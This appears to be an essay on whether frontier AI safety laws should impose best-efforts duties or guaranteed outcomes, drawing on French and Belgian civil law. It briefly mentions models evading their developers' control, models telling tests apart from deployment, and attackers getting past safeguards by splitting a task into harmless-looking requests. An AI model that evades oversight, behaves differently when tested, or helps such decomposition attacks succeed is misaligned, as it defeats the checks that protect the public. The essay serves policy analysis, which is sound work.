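# Should Frontier AI Safety Duties Be Best-Efforts Obligations or Guaranteed Outcomes?

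## Two ways to word a safety duty

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have begun to place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They can word such a duty to require that the company take reasonable care to prevent a harm, or to require that the harm not happen. A careful company whose models never hurt anyone satisfies both wordings. The choice determines what a careful company owes when its model does damage anyway, and whether a careless company has broken the law before anything goes wrong. In September 2026, US senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should have the power to ask developers for proof of reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three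 serious federal bills.

### Frontier models and the harms at issue

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) define frontier AI systems as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced systems in existence. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and computer code, producing images or operating a computer on a user's behalf. Because the most advanced systems keep changing, statutes usually rely on something easier to measure, the computing power used in training. California's frontier AI statute (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Other rules use different names for roughly the same group of models. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining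 "Frontier Model"* lists "dual-use foundation models" from a US executive order and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" from the European Union's AI Act.

Safety duties for these models address two kinds of harm. People may misuse a model, for example to build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems, or the model itself may act against its developer's intentions. The California statute covers a model that evades its developer's control, and one that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Under the statute, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

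A developer cannot simply design such behaviour out of a model, because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model as a network of simple processing units with connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the connection strengths whenever the output is wrong. The developer then refines the model by rewarding wanted outputs and penalising unwanted ones. So the developer chooses the data, the training goals and the feedback, but the patterns that produce any given answer form inside the network, and researchers still understand them poorly.

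Testing closes only part of that gap. According to the same report, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, test performance does not reliably predict risk in use, and models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Whether the law requires effort or an outcome matters because developers can do a lot to lower the odds of harm but cannot confirm, by examining a finished model, that harm is impossible.

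### The surgeon and the carrier

A duty of conduct requires a party to act with a stated level of care towards a goal. A party that takes that care meets the duty even if it misses the goal. A duty of result requires a party to bring about or prevent a stated outcome. A party that fails to do so breaches the duty unless a recognised excuse applies. Lawyers have long used both in contracts. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, model rules for international commerce that appear in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, a party with a duty of conduct must make the efforts that "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would make.

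A surgeon normally owes a duty of conduct. *The Responsibility of Doctors for Mistakes*, from the Quebec legal-information service Éducaloi, explains that doctors do not have to guarantee a cure. A judge compares the doctor with a reasonably careful and skilled colleague. For a diagnosis, the judge asks whether the doctor used current methods, ordered the necessary tests, referred the patient to a specialist when needed and consulted colleagues when in doubt. A doctor who did these things has met the legal duty, even if the patient does not recover. Once the doctor has made the proper effort, the patient bears the risk that treatment fails, as Lando (2004) explains in *Non-Performance (Breach) of Contracts*. *The doctor and the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982* (Bell, 2018) observes that English law has taken much the same view of doctors for centuries.

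A carrier owes a result, which is that the parcel arrives. *Article L133-1 of the French Commercial code*, French Business Law's translation of the French rule, makes the carrier liable for lost goods except in cases of force majeure, and no contract term can change that. Force majeure, or external cause, means an event outside the carrier's control that it could neither foresee nor avoid. A sender whose goods are lost does not have to prove that the driver was at fault, and the carrier cannot escape liability by proving that the driver took every care. Helesbeux (2023), in *L'exonération de la responsabilité du transporteur pour cas de force majeure*, lists only two grounds that release the carrier, an external cause or the sender's own fault.

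Helesbeux was commenting on *Chambre commerciale — 5 juillet 2023* (2023), a decision by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, about a lorryload of dairy products. Danone hired a haulier, TRSO, in February 2016, while farmers were protesting across the country. Protesters stopped the lorry at a roadblock, made the driver get out and handed three of the 24 pallets to people in passing cars. Danone and its insurer sued for about €63,000. Because the goods had not arrived, TRSO had to pay unless it had an excuse. The judges accepted that a blockade was foreseeable, since the unions had announced the protest the day before. But TRSO could not have known where the roadblocks would be, or that protesters would take the cargo and give it away, so it owed nothing. Questions about routes and traffic news come close to questions about care, but ordinary prudence would not have been enough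 to excuse the haulier. The event had to be one it could neither foresee nor resist, and Helesbeux wonders whether delaying the trip might have avoided the loss.

The same professional can owe both kinds of duty. Éducaloi points out that a surgeon need not cure the patient but must operate on the correct leg. The wording of a promise can also change the duty. In *Hawkins v. McGee*, an American case about a hand operation, the court treated the surgeon's estimate of a few days in hospital as only a prediction. The patient's claim rested on testimony that the surgeon had guaranteed "a hundred per cent perfect hand". A single contract can contain both kinds of duty too. In Lando's example of a computer sold with a program, the seller is strictly liable for hardware defects but, without a specific promise, owes only best efforts to make the software perform its functions.

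### What the duty demands, who pays, and what follows a breach

Arguments about AI law often conflate what a duty requires, who pays for any harm and the penalty for breaking the rule. The dairy case shows that these are separate. TRSO had the duty to deliver. Danone's insurer had already compensated Danone and was suing to recover the money, so after the ruling the loss stayed with the insurer, which had never promised to deliver anything. The case involved no punishment.

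Under strict liability, someone must pay for harm they caused, careless or not, so they may have to pay without having breached any duty of care. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach and an injury that the breach caused, according to the three-part test in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018). A developer that skips its safety tests but injures no one has therefore breached its duty, but owes no compensation for negligence.

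A regulator may still act against it. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty for breaches of the state's frontier AI statute, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains, and a breach such as failing to publish a required document need not harm anyone. The European AI Act requires corrective action when a high-risk system does not meet its requirements. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) classes this as a "contrary-to-duty" obligation because it arises only once someone has violated the original one. The same conduct can also be both a crime and a civil wrong, as *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes about AI in particular. Recent proposals in Congress differ in similar ways. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft to help injured people sue developers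 and a separate Senate framework on catastrophic risk. The senators in Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* wanted criminal as well as civil liability.

The separation is not strict. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, written by a US expert committee, treats liability after an accident as a kind of regulatory command, because the prospect of paying changes what people do beforehand. Its example is the sign that cleaners put out on a wet floor. That seems right about incentives, but the legal position differs. A company that owes only compensation may decide to run the risk and pay for any damage, whereas a company that breaks a duty has done something the law forbids, even if it can pay for the damage.

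### Four cases

Suppose a developer releases a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and the law names one harm for it to prevent: the use of the model in a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage. A careful developer tests for this ability before release, brings in outside testers, blocks dangerous requests and watches for suspicious accounts. A careless one skips the tests to meet a launch date and leaves the monitoring switched off. Either developer may or may not see its model used in such an attack. Leaving external causes aside, the outcomes are these:

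| Case | Duty of conduct | Duty of result |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer, no harm | Kept | Kept |
| Careful developer, harm | Kept | Broken |
| Careless developer, no harm | Broken | Kept |
| Careless developer, harm | Broken | Broken |

Best-efforts and guaranteed-outcome duties differ only in how they treat a careful developer whose model does harm and a careless developer whose model does none, so the dispute over how to word AI safety duties is about these two cases.

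In the careful developer's case, an attacker gets past the safeguards by breaking the job into small, innocent-looking requests, a method that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says still sometimes works. The developer did everything a prudent company would have done, so it has met a duty of conduct but breached a duty of result. Under a duty of conduct, the victims would need some other rule to claim compensation. Under a duty of result, the developer might plead an external cause, since the attacker is an outsider, as the protesters were in the dairy case. But the developer was testing for exactly this sort of misuse, so it would struggle to call the attack unforeseeable. It might have a better argument if the method of attack were wholly new.

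The careless developer may be lucky, because nobody capable of the attack happens to try it. The regulator then has no breach to enforce under a duty of result, whereas under a duty of conduct the developer has been in breach since the day of release. Because catastrophes are rare, a careless developer will be in this position on almost any given day, and if its duty covers only the final harm, the regulator cannot act until that harm has happened.

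### What the duty is about

In that example the result was the absence of a catastrophe, but it could be something else. Either kind of duty can apply to the developer's process, the model's behaviour in tests, or harm in the world. Whom the law covers is a separate question. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A legislature could follow that advice and still apply its duties to process, test behaviour, or harm.

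The National Academies committee gives examples of all three from older industries. A firm may have to set up a safety management programme (process), show that an electrical component passes a test for shock resistance (tested behaviour), or avoid a transport accident (harm). The committee sorts rules by whether they require means or ends. This is similar to the distinction between conduct and result, but the two do not match exactly. A rule that tells a firm to install a particular type of valve requires a means, but it is still a duty of result, though a narrow one, because a sincere attempt to install the valve would not satisfy it.

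Much the same is true of duties to publish documents. California requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. This is a duty of result, since a developer has either published the framework or not, but it covers only process, so a developer can comply fully and still cause a disaster. Writing about the committee's work in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), Cary Coglianese and Thomas Menzies note that rules requiring a management system do not require a firm to show that it has reduced the risk of a major accident, which would be especially hard to show when the accidents are complex and rare.

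A safety duty can apply to a model's behaviour in tests, which is a middle ground between requiring paperwork and requiring that no disaster occurs. Schuett and colleagues contrast a broad principle, that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", with a specific rule that developers must evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. The specific rule concerns process, since developers satisfy it by running the evaluation, whatever the score. If it also set a maximum score that a model must not exceed before release, it would become a duty of result about the model.

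Developers control the results of some safety duties more than others. Éducaloi's *Rights and Responsibilities of Service Providers in Contracts for Services* explains that a service provider normally owes a result when neither chance nor outside events can influence it, as when a technician has to install software correctly. Publishing a document fits that description. Passing a fixed test fits it fairly well, because the developer can keep working on the model, or hold it back, until it passes. Preventing strangers from ever using the model to attack a power grid does not fit it at all, because the result depends partly on what they do.

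Attaching the duty of result to a test also changes the answers in the two disputed cases. The careful developer has met its duty if its model passes the required test, even if an attacker later does damage with it. The careless developer is in breach as soon as it releases a model that would fail the test, before anyone is hurt. It avoids breach only if its model passes by luck or the test measures the wrong thing.

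## Obligations of means, result and guarantee in civil law

The distinction between duties of conduct and duties of result comes from French civil law, a tradition of written codes that Belgium and Quebec share. Lawyers in these systems call the first an *obligation de moyens* (obligation of means) and the second an *obligation de résultat* (obligation of result). They also recognise an *obligation de garantie* (obligation of guarantee), a duty of result that allows no excuse. The party that owes the duty is called the debtor and the party owed it is called the creditor, even when no money is involved.

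### Demogue and the two articles

The Napoleonic Code of 1804 did not mention obligations of means, result or guarantee, but two of its articles seemed to conflict on when a debtor is liable. Diesse (2004) compares them in *Les applications de l’article 1147 du Code civil de 1804 à 2004*. Article 1137 required someone looking after a thing to take the care of a *bon père de famille* (literally "good father of a family"), meaning a prudent person. Under article 1147, a debtor who performed late or not at all had to pay damages, even if they had acted in good faith, unless they showed that an external cause was responsible. A warehouse that lost a customer's goods despite taking every precaution would therefore seem to owe nothing under article 1137, but to owe damages under article 1147 unless it could show an external cause such as a flood.

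In the fifth volume of his treatise on obligations (1925), the French jurist René Demogue offered a way to read articles 1137 and 1147 together. He argued that some debtors promise only to be diligent, while others promise a definite result. *Le point sur les obligations de moyens et de résultat* (Colson, 2024) explains that later scholars assigned article 1137 to duties of diligence and article 1147 to duties of result, and that Belgium's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, adopted the scheme. Ambroise Colin and Henri Capitant read article 1137 more narrowly, which would have removed the conflict without a new theory. They took it to cover only the safekeeping of specific things, and article 1147 to cover everything else. On that reading, a debtor who fails to perform is normally liable unless it can prove an external cause.

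Scholars disagree about what Demogue was trying to do. Many think he wanted to reconcile the two articles. Diesse finds it no less convincing that he began with the case law, where courts expected ordinary diligence from some debtors and a specific act from others. According to Dubuisson's *Questions choisies en droit de la responsabilité contractuelle* (1998), Demogue mainly wanted to show that liability in contract and in tort (for wrongs done outside any contract) has a common basis in fault. The creditor must prove fault when the debtor owed care, but the law presumes it when the debtor missed a promised result. None of this required sorting every legal duty into one of two classes. Henri and Léon Mazeaud did that later, in both contract and tort, as Perret recounts in *Analyse critique de la jurisprudence récente en matière de responsabilité médicale* (1972).

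### What depends on the label

Under a duty of means, the creditor has to prove that the debtor did less than a prudent person would have done. Under a duty of result, the creditor only has to prove that the result was not achieved, and the debtor is liable unless it proves an external cause. Dubuisson adds that the law then presumes both that the debtor was at fault and that its fault caused the loss.

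The choice between a duty of means and a duty of result matters most when nobody can find out what went wrong. Suppose investigators establish that attackers used a developer's model to shut down a power grid, but never discover how they got past its safeguards. If the developer owed only a duty of means, the victims lose because they cannot prove that it was careless. A duty of result would make the developer liable, since it cannot identify an outside event that would excuse it. The victims would still have to prove that the result was not achieved, in this case by showing that the attackers used that developer's model. Dubuisson observes that even this can be difficult, as when the owner of goods has to prove that they never arrived. A duty of result therefore does not help the victims if nobody can tell which company's model the attackers used.

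As Perret reports, the French jurist André Tunc distinguished duties of means from duties of result by how far chance affects the outcome, not by how much care they require. A heart operation demands far more vigilance than moving a crate, yet the surgeon owes a duty of means and the haulier a duty of result. The Quebec jurist Paul-André Crépeau, by contrast, described the difference as one of intensity. Both views have some merit, since a duty of result is harder on the debtor once something has gone wrong but need not require more careful work beforehand. A legislature that gives frontier developers a duty of conduct can therefore still set the standard of care as high as it likes.

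### The Belgian code and the UNIDROIT Principles

For most of its history, the distinction was found in textbooks and judgments. France did not add it to its code when it reformed its contract law in 2016, but Belgium has codified it in Article 5.72 of the Belgian Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2023. The article defines an obligation of means as one under which the debtor must take all the care of a prudent and reasonable person to reach a certain result, and the creditor must prove fault. Under an obligation of result, the debtor must reach the result. If it does not, the law presumes its fault unless it demonstrates force majeure. The explanatory memorandum, which Colson quotes, describes these as default rules. A judge must look first at what the parties said or meant, and use the definitions to help interpret it.

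The UNIDROIT Principles make the same distinction without mentioning proof. Article 5.1.4 of UNIDROIT's 2016 edition covers both duties to achieve a specific result and duties of best efforts, which it measures by a reasonable-person standard. Both rules begin "To the extent that", so one obligation can include both kinds of duty. The official commentary compares two distributors. One promises to sell 15,000 items in a year, sells 13,000 and is in breach. The other promises its best efforts to expand sales, so it must advertise, visit customers and provide proper service, but need not reach any particular figure. Under the commentary, a highly specialised firm chosen for its expertise is also expected to make more effort than a less sophisticated one.

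Article 5.1.5 then gives a non-exhaustive list of four factors for deciding which duty a party has taken on: the wording of the contract, its price and other terms, the degree of risk normally involved in reaching the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance.

### Six grades of duty

Two labels are too coarse for many duties, so courts and scholars have developed intermediate grades, which Colson arranges from lightest to heaviest. The examples in the table come from Colson and Dubuisson, and most of them are from the old civil code.

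| Grade | What the victim must prove | What excuses the debtor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightened means | The debtor was careless, judged by its own habits | It needs no excuse unless the victim proves carelessness | A person who looks after someone's belongings for free |
| Means | The debtor took less care than a prudent person | It needs no excuse unless the victim proves carelessness | A doctor treating a patient |
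| Reinforced means | The debtor fell below a stricter standard of prudence | It needs no excuse unless the victim proves carelessness | A borrower, who must risk their own property before the borrowed thing |
| Attenuated result | The result is missing | Proof that it was not at fault | A tenant whose rented home suffers damage |
| Result | The result is missing | Proof of an external cause | A carrier of goods |
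| Guarantee | The result is missing | Nothing | A farmer who leases livestock and bears even accidental losses |

In the earlier example of a careful developer whose model an attacker misuses, the victims probably lose under any of the three grades of means, since they would have to show a failure of care that did not happen. Under an attenuated duty of result, the developer wins if its records show that it was careful. Under an ordinary duty of result, those records are not enough, and the developer has to show that it could neither foresee nor avoid the attack. Under a guarantee, it is in breach whatever it shows.

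The categories in the middle of the scale are less distinct than they look in the table. Diesse complains that courts move between reinforced means and attenuated result without noticing, although the burden of proof falls on a different party in each. The distinction between attenuated and ordinary result is also contested. Tunc equated proving an external cause with proving the absence of fault. Dubuisson thinks an external cause is harder to prove, because the debtor normally has to identify what caused the loss, or at least show that it can only have come from outside. Belgian cases about cars stolen from garages show how small the difference can be. In 1990 the Brussels court of appeal required a garage to prove an external cause and would not accept general evidence that it had been careful. A year later the Cour de cassation allowed a judge to treat a theft as an external cause where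 no fault of the car's keeper had contributed to it. The two rulings could lead to opposite outcomes for a developer when criminals misuse its model.

Guarantees are rare, and writers disagree about which duties qualify. Colson gives a seller's liability for hidden defects as the classic example. Dubuisson warns against confusing such statutory warranties with true guarantees, and classes the warranties in principle as duties of result. He reserves the term guarantee for cases where debtors have expressly agreed to answer for accidents or the acts of third parties.

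### How courts classify a duty

If a statute required developers to prevent a billion-dollar cyberattack but did not say whether they owed care or the outcome, a civil-law court would first look at the statute's wording. Belgian law makes carriers liable if goods do not arrive, except in cases of force majeure, which is enough to show that they owe a result. A statute requiring developers to take reasonable care would just as clearly create an obligation of means, but the word "prevent" could fit either kind of obligation. If the duty came from a contract, the court would also look at what the parties wrote. The UNIDROIT commentary contrasts a builder who undertakes that work "will be completed before 31 December" with one who undertakes only to try. A developer can include such terms in its customer contracts, but the people who lose power in an attack have no contract with it.

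When a contract doesn't clearly say whether it requires diligence or a result, courts most often ask how uncertain the outcome is. UNIDROIT gives the example of a space agency that agrees to put a satellite into orbit when 22% of past launches have failed. The agency can't be expected to guarantee success, so it owes only the diligence that the state of the technology allows. A supplier that agrees to deliver 20 tons of steel on 30 June faces no special risk, so it owes the delivery itself. But counting past failures would be a poor way to apply this test to catastrophes. On almost any day, almost no model contributes to a billion-dollar attack, which makes prevention look as routine as delivering steel, but even careless developers have that record.

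Tunc's version of the test works better for rare events. He asked whether chance plays so small a part that a court can presume fault when the result is missed. The answer depends on how much care reduces the risk. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and carelessness makes a catastrophic attack ten times as likely. Once an attack has happened, the odds are ten to one that the developer was careless, whether such attacks happen once a year or once a century. If carelessness only doubles the risk, the odds are two to one, and a presumption of fault would be wrong in a third of cases. Frontier models have hardly any track record from which to estimate how much carelessness raises the risk, and for now that uncertainty favours a duty of means.

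It does so only for the final harm. A lawyer has an obligation of means to try to win a case but an obligation of result to file documents on time, because the lawyer controls whether the deadline is met. A developer likewise controls whether it runs a required test. Dubuisson notes that an obligation of result requires success to be likely enough for the creditor to count on it legitimately, but not certain.

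Courts tend to find a duty of means when the victim takes an active part, because the outcome then depends on something the debtor cannot control, and a duty of result when the victim can do nothing except trust the debtor. The French Cour de cassation held in 1986 that a chairlift operator owed only a duty of means while skiers were getting on and off, because they took an active part at those moments. The Brussels court of appeal applied the same reasoning to a car wash in 1996. The operator owed a duty of means for how clean the car came out, which depends on several factors, but a duty of result for the safety of the machinery, because the driver has to sit still.

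People harmed by an attack on a power grid are as passive as the driver in the car wash. They did not choose the model, write its instructions or have any chance to protect themselves from it, which favours a duty of result. Customers are less passive because what they get from a model depends heavily on what they ask it to do and whether they check the answer. The attacker is also active but is not the creditor. Civil law usually treats an outsider's interference as a possible excuse, as it did with the protesters who gave away Danone's dairy products, and it can do so without lowering the duty owed to the victim.

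Professional status is harder to apply. According to Colson, courts find a duty of result more readily when the debtor is a professional, and a frontier developer certainly is one. Demogue used a narrower test. He thought that members of the liberal professions, such as doctors and lawyers, owed obligations of means, while those in trades, from labourers to architects, usually owed obligations of result because the right technique would almost surely produce the result. The technique used to train models gives no such assurance, so on his test developers look more like doctors, however industrial their business. Dubuisson rejects the test as a bourgeois view of society that favours the liberal professions and trusts too much in technology. He would instead ask who has accepted the risk that the technique fails.

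The developer's greater access to proof clearly favours a duty of result. The developer holds the training records, test reports and logs of what users asked the model to do. A hospital that lost power has none of these and would struggle to show which precaution the developer missed. But a court can respond to that imbalance by shifting the burden of proof, without imposing a duty of result. Dubuisson describes two French decisions in which the Cour de cassation made a doctor, and then a lawyer, prove that they had properly informed their patient or client. The court relied on the general rules of evidence and did not say that either owed a result.

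The risk of bodily injury is also a reason to treat a duty as one of result. Dubuisson reports an argument that nobody ever accepts a risk to their own body, so every duty to keep people safe should be a duty of result. He resists it because it replaces an assessment of the actual risk with the victim's expectation of safety. Medicine is a counterexample, since every treatment puts the patient's body at stake and doctors still owe a duty of means. The argument from bodily injury is stronger when the victims are outside the activity, as many would be in some AI catastrophes, and weaker when an attack only destroys property.

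These criteria do not lead to a single answer, and civil law assigns them no fixed weights, except that the wording of the law or contract comes first. The victims' lack of evidence is a reason to move the burden of proof to the developer, and the uncertainty of the outcome is a reason to let a careful developer escape liability. An attenuated duty of result does both, so it is the closest fit for the final harm unless a legislature decides that strangers' passive role and physical safety should outweigh the uncertainty.

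### Objections to the distinction

Perret argues that the distinction cannot tell anyone what a debtor owes, because it only classifies the duty afterwards. Belgian rulings on sterilisation support this, since courts reached different conclusions about the same operation with the same risk. Courts in Antwerp and Mechelen held in 1992 that a doctor who performs a sterilisation owes permanent infertility. A court in Hasselt had held in 1989 that the small risk of a natural reversal ruled out any duty of result, and another Antwerp decision took that view in 1994. Dubuisson, who collects these cases, concedes that when a contract is silent, asking what the parties would have agreed is artificial. He thinks that judges often pursue a policy of compensating and preventing harm, and that their reasons mix analysis with what they find desirable.

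He replies that the distinction will never sort every duty rigorously, but that it gives judges useful reference points when neither the law nor the contract does. Tunc was more confident and cited the bank strongbox as proof. Demogue had said that a bank renting out a strongbox owes only diligence against theft, while Capitant had said that it must ensure the customer can take the contents back. Tunc concluded that the bank owes a result because chance plays only a small role. If the bank does nothing wrong, the contents will almost certainly still be there. This reasoning works for strongboxes because banks have long experience of them, but it would work less well for a new kind of AI model. The objection also has less force against legislators than against judges, since a statute can classify a duty before any harm occurs.

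Another complaint is that most contracts contain both kinds of duty, as the lawyer and the car wash show. This is a problem only for someone who wants to put a whole contract or profession under one label. It makes sense to classify each duty separately, and a law on frontier AI can do the same with testing, reporting and the prevention of harm. In a related criticism of the Belgian code, Colson welcomes article 5.72 but regrets that it defines only two kinds of duty, even though the intermediate grades change who must prove what.

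Perret also objects that the theory confuses what a debtor owes with who has to prove it. The attenuated duty of result supports this objection. A tenant who can escape liability by proving the absence of fault owes much the same care as someone with a duty of means, but bears the burden of proof. The Belgian legislature joined the two questions deliberately, since the memorandum says that the definitions settle both the content of a duty and the burden of proof. That is convenient for ordinary contracts, but legislators drafting an AI statute might do better to answer the questions separately, because they may want to make developers prove their care without making them promise an outcome.

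*The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, attacks the distinction more fundamentally. It argues that the distinction rests on treating *causa*, the reason the law enforces a promise, as the promisor's own motive, when a promise is enforceable because of the exchange between the parties, which is common to all contractual obligations. Even if this is right about contracts, it matters little for a safety statute, which binds a developer because a legislature enacted it, whether or not the developer received anything in return.

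### From contracts to strangers

Most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no contract with the developer, so it matters whether a distinction developed for contracts can apply to them. Article 5.72 is among the Belgian code's rules on contracts, and the code's general article on fault, 5.225, refers to it in wording Colson finds ambiguous. But Patrick Wéry, who co-chaired the commission that prepared the reform, has confirmed that the distinction also applies outside contract, and Belgian courts had applied it there for years. They have held that a hospital has an obligation of means to let people move around its premises safely, and that the Belgian state has an obligation of result to hold trials within a reasonable time.

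The definitions, the grades and the rules on proof therefore carry over without much difficulty, but some of the reasons for choosing between the grades do not. Dubuisson stresses that someone who commits a tort, unlike a debtor in contract, has made no commitment to the victim. A court has no shared intention to look for. Price, one of the UNIDROIT factors, gives no guidance either, because the victim bought nothing. The comparison with doctors is also weaker. A doctor owes only means partly because the patient accepts, or ought to accept, the element of chance in treatment. A household that loses its heating when someone uses a model to attack the grid has not accepted that kind of risk, and may get no benefit from the model.

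When there is no promise to interpret, classifying a duty means choosing who should bear the risk, and for a new technology that choice falls mainly to the legislature. The general law of tort starts from conduct. Everyone owes others the care of a prudent person in the same circumstances, and a professional owes the care of a prudent professional. Courts have sometimes turned safety duties into duties of result on their own initiative, but a legislature that wants frontier developers to owe strangers a result would be wise to say so in the statute and specify which excuses it will accept.

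## Safety duties that courts have reclassified or read strictly

When a statute or contract leaves unclear whether a safety duty requires best efforts or a guaranteed result, judges have to decide, and they sometimes change their minds. French judges imposed a duty of result on employers in 2002 and softened it in 2015. French hospitals, a Danish builder of wind farm foundations and the British government have litigated the same distinction. Several of the defendants had followed the accepted practice of their time, and a frontier developer would probably argue that it had done the same after a catastrophe.

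### French employers and asbestos

Since 1898, French workers injured on the job have received fixed compensation without having to prove that the employer was at fault. To get more, they must prove an "inexcusable fault" by the employer. Héas (2016) explains that a 1941 judgment had defined this as a fault of exceptional gravity, so few victims could prove it. On 28 February 2002, in a group of asbestos cases, the Cour de cassation made inexcusable fault much easier to prove. It ruled that the employment contract imposes a duty of result for safety, and that a breach is inexcusable if the employer knew or should have known of the danger and did not take the necessary measures. Tournaux (2012) describes this as a way round the limits on fixed compensation. Desbarats thinks the judges wanted more prevention as well as more generous payments.

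The Cour de cassation's *Cass. Soc. 28 février 2002 n°99 18.389* (2002) concerned a woman who worked for the asbestos-cement company Eternit from 1949 to 1959 and later developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Eternit argued that France had no rules specific to asbestos dust until August 1977, 18 years after she left. It also argued that asbestos was legal throughout and that it had always been ahead of the authorities, having introduced wet grinding in 1952. The appeal court had found that Eternit knew or should have known of the danger and had not done what was necessary. The Cour de cassation held that these findings were enough to rule against Eternit despite its arguments.

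Another employer won on the same day. It did not use asbestos as a raw material, and its employee had not worked directly with the asbestos, which was present only in heat shields. The judges accepted that, given the science of the time, this employer might not have known of the danger. So although the court called the duty one of result, victims seeking the extra compensation still had to show something close to negligence. A developer whose own tests had revealed a dangerous capability would be in Eternit's position, and could not defend itself by arguing that no AI-specific rule existed yet. A developer would have a better defence if nobody in the field had suspected that models could have such a capability.

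The duty became stricter as it spread. From 2005 the court applied it to ordinary disputes between workers and employers, first over passive smoking and then over violence and harassment. In 2010 it held that an employer had breached its duty when an employee suffered harassment, even if the employer had taken steps to stop it. CMS's *L’obligation de sécurité de résultat*, written by a lawyer who advises companies on employment law, cites a 2013 decision that an employer could not escape liability by proving that it was not at fault. An external cause remained a defence, but a narrow one. Héas mentions a case in which the employer's wife attacked an employee, and the court did not accept that as force majeure.

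### Air France and the return to precautions

In the Air France case, a cabin crew member who had witnessed the attacks of 11 September 2001 had a panic attack on his way to a flight in April 2006. He later sued the airline for failing to protect his health. Air France had arranged for medical staff to meet the crew on their return from New York, and had someone on duty day and night to refer them to psychiatrists if necessary. Doctors examined him four times between 2002 and 2005 and found him fit to work each time. He argued that the airline should have offered him an individual debriefing and monitored him afterwards, and that its risk assessment did not mention post-traumatic stress.

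The Cour de cassation (2015) rejected his claim. It held that an employer does not breach its safety duty if it proves it took all the measures required by two articles of the Labour Code, which set out a general duty to prevent harm and nine principles of prevention. Air France might well have won under the old rule too, because the only medical evidence dated from 2008 and the appeal court had found no connection between it and the attacks.

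A power station worker who had breathed asbestos dust sued the electricity company EDF. He was still healthy but said he lived in constant fear of falling ill. A Paris appeal court awarded him €10,000, reasoning that his exposure was itself proof of a breach and refusing to consider the precautions EDF said it had taken. The Cour de cassation (2019), sitting in its most senior formation, overturned the award because the appeal court should have examined EDF's evidence of those precautions. In the same judgment, it allowed many more workers to bring such claims by dropping a rule that had restricted them to employees of certain listed sites.

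Lawyers disagree about what to call the new duty. CMS reports that some see it as a reinforced duty of means. Héas classes it as an attenuated duty of result because the employer still has to prove that it took the measures. His classification is correct on Colson's scale. He also doubts that the court intended a complete reversal. The Air France judgment still used the phrase "obligation of result" in its conclusion, and it did not deal with inexcusable fault.

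Under the Air France rule, a developer that followed accepted practice could win only if that practice included everything the law required and the developer had kept records to prove it. Air France could show who had met the crew and when doctors had examined the claimant. A developer would need similar records of its tests, safeguards and response to warnings.

### Whether the strict duty discouraged prevention

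Employers had long complained that the duty of result was counterproductive. The Lecocq report on workplace health, submitted to the French government in 2018 and available from Vie publique, sets out their argument. If every accident proves that the precautions were inadequate, a company that spent heavily on safety is in the same legal position as one that spent nothing, so companies have little reason to invest in it. CMS makes the same point and adds that automatic liability encouraged artificial lawsuits.

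The argument leaves out the accidents that precautions prevent. Suppose a precaution costs €50,000 and reduces the chance of a €1 million claim from 10% to 4%. It saves an average of €60,000 in damages, so an employer with a strict duty of result should still pay for it. If it reduces the chance only to 8%, it saves €20,000 and the employer does better to skip it. Now suppose the law requires this precaution and protects any employer that can prove it complied. Compliance then removes the whole expected cost of €100,000, so the employer will pay for the precaution in either case. A defence based on care therefore gives companies a stronger reason to take the measures the law requires, but no financial reason to go further. A duty of result gives them a financial reason to take any measure that prevents enough harm to cover its cost, even if no regulator has thought of it.

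The evidence from France does not show which effect was larger. The Lecocq report attributes the complaint to employers' representatives and gives no accident figures to support it. It also notes that the more lenient rulings did not seem to have convinced employers, which suggests that their attitudes depended on more than the wording of the duty. Attac France, a campaign group, replied that dropping the word "result" would leave a duty that companies could satisfy merely on paper. Héas likewise feared that too light a duty would weaken prevention. Both worries apply more strongly to frontier AI, where nobody yet has a settled list of measures that work. A developer protected by an existing list might have little incentive to look for new dangers.

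### Infections in French hospitals

French medical law moved in a similar direction, but Parliament made the final change. The *Mercier* case concerned a woman whose face was damaged by X-ray treatment for a nasal complaint. On 20 May 1936, the Cour de cassation held that her doctor had promised conscientious and attentive care, in line with established science, and not a cure. French courts applied this duty of means for decades, even when treatment went badly wrong.

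Patients accept that an operation may not work, but not that the operating theatre may be contaminated. On 29 June 1999, in cases about staphylococcus infections caught in hospital, the Cour de cassation held that clinics and doctors owed a duty of result, so proof that staff had followed the hygiene rules was no longer a sufficient defence. Héas lists this with several other safety duties of result, including those for blood transfusions and fairground rides, and justifies them mainly by the control that the party owing the duty has over the activity. An anaesthetised patient is as passive as the driver in the car wash, and cannot find out which instrument someone failed to sterilise.

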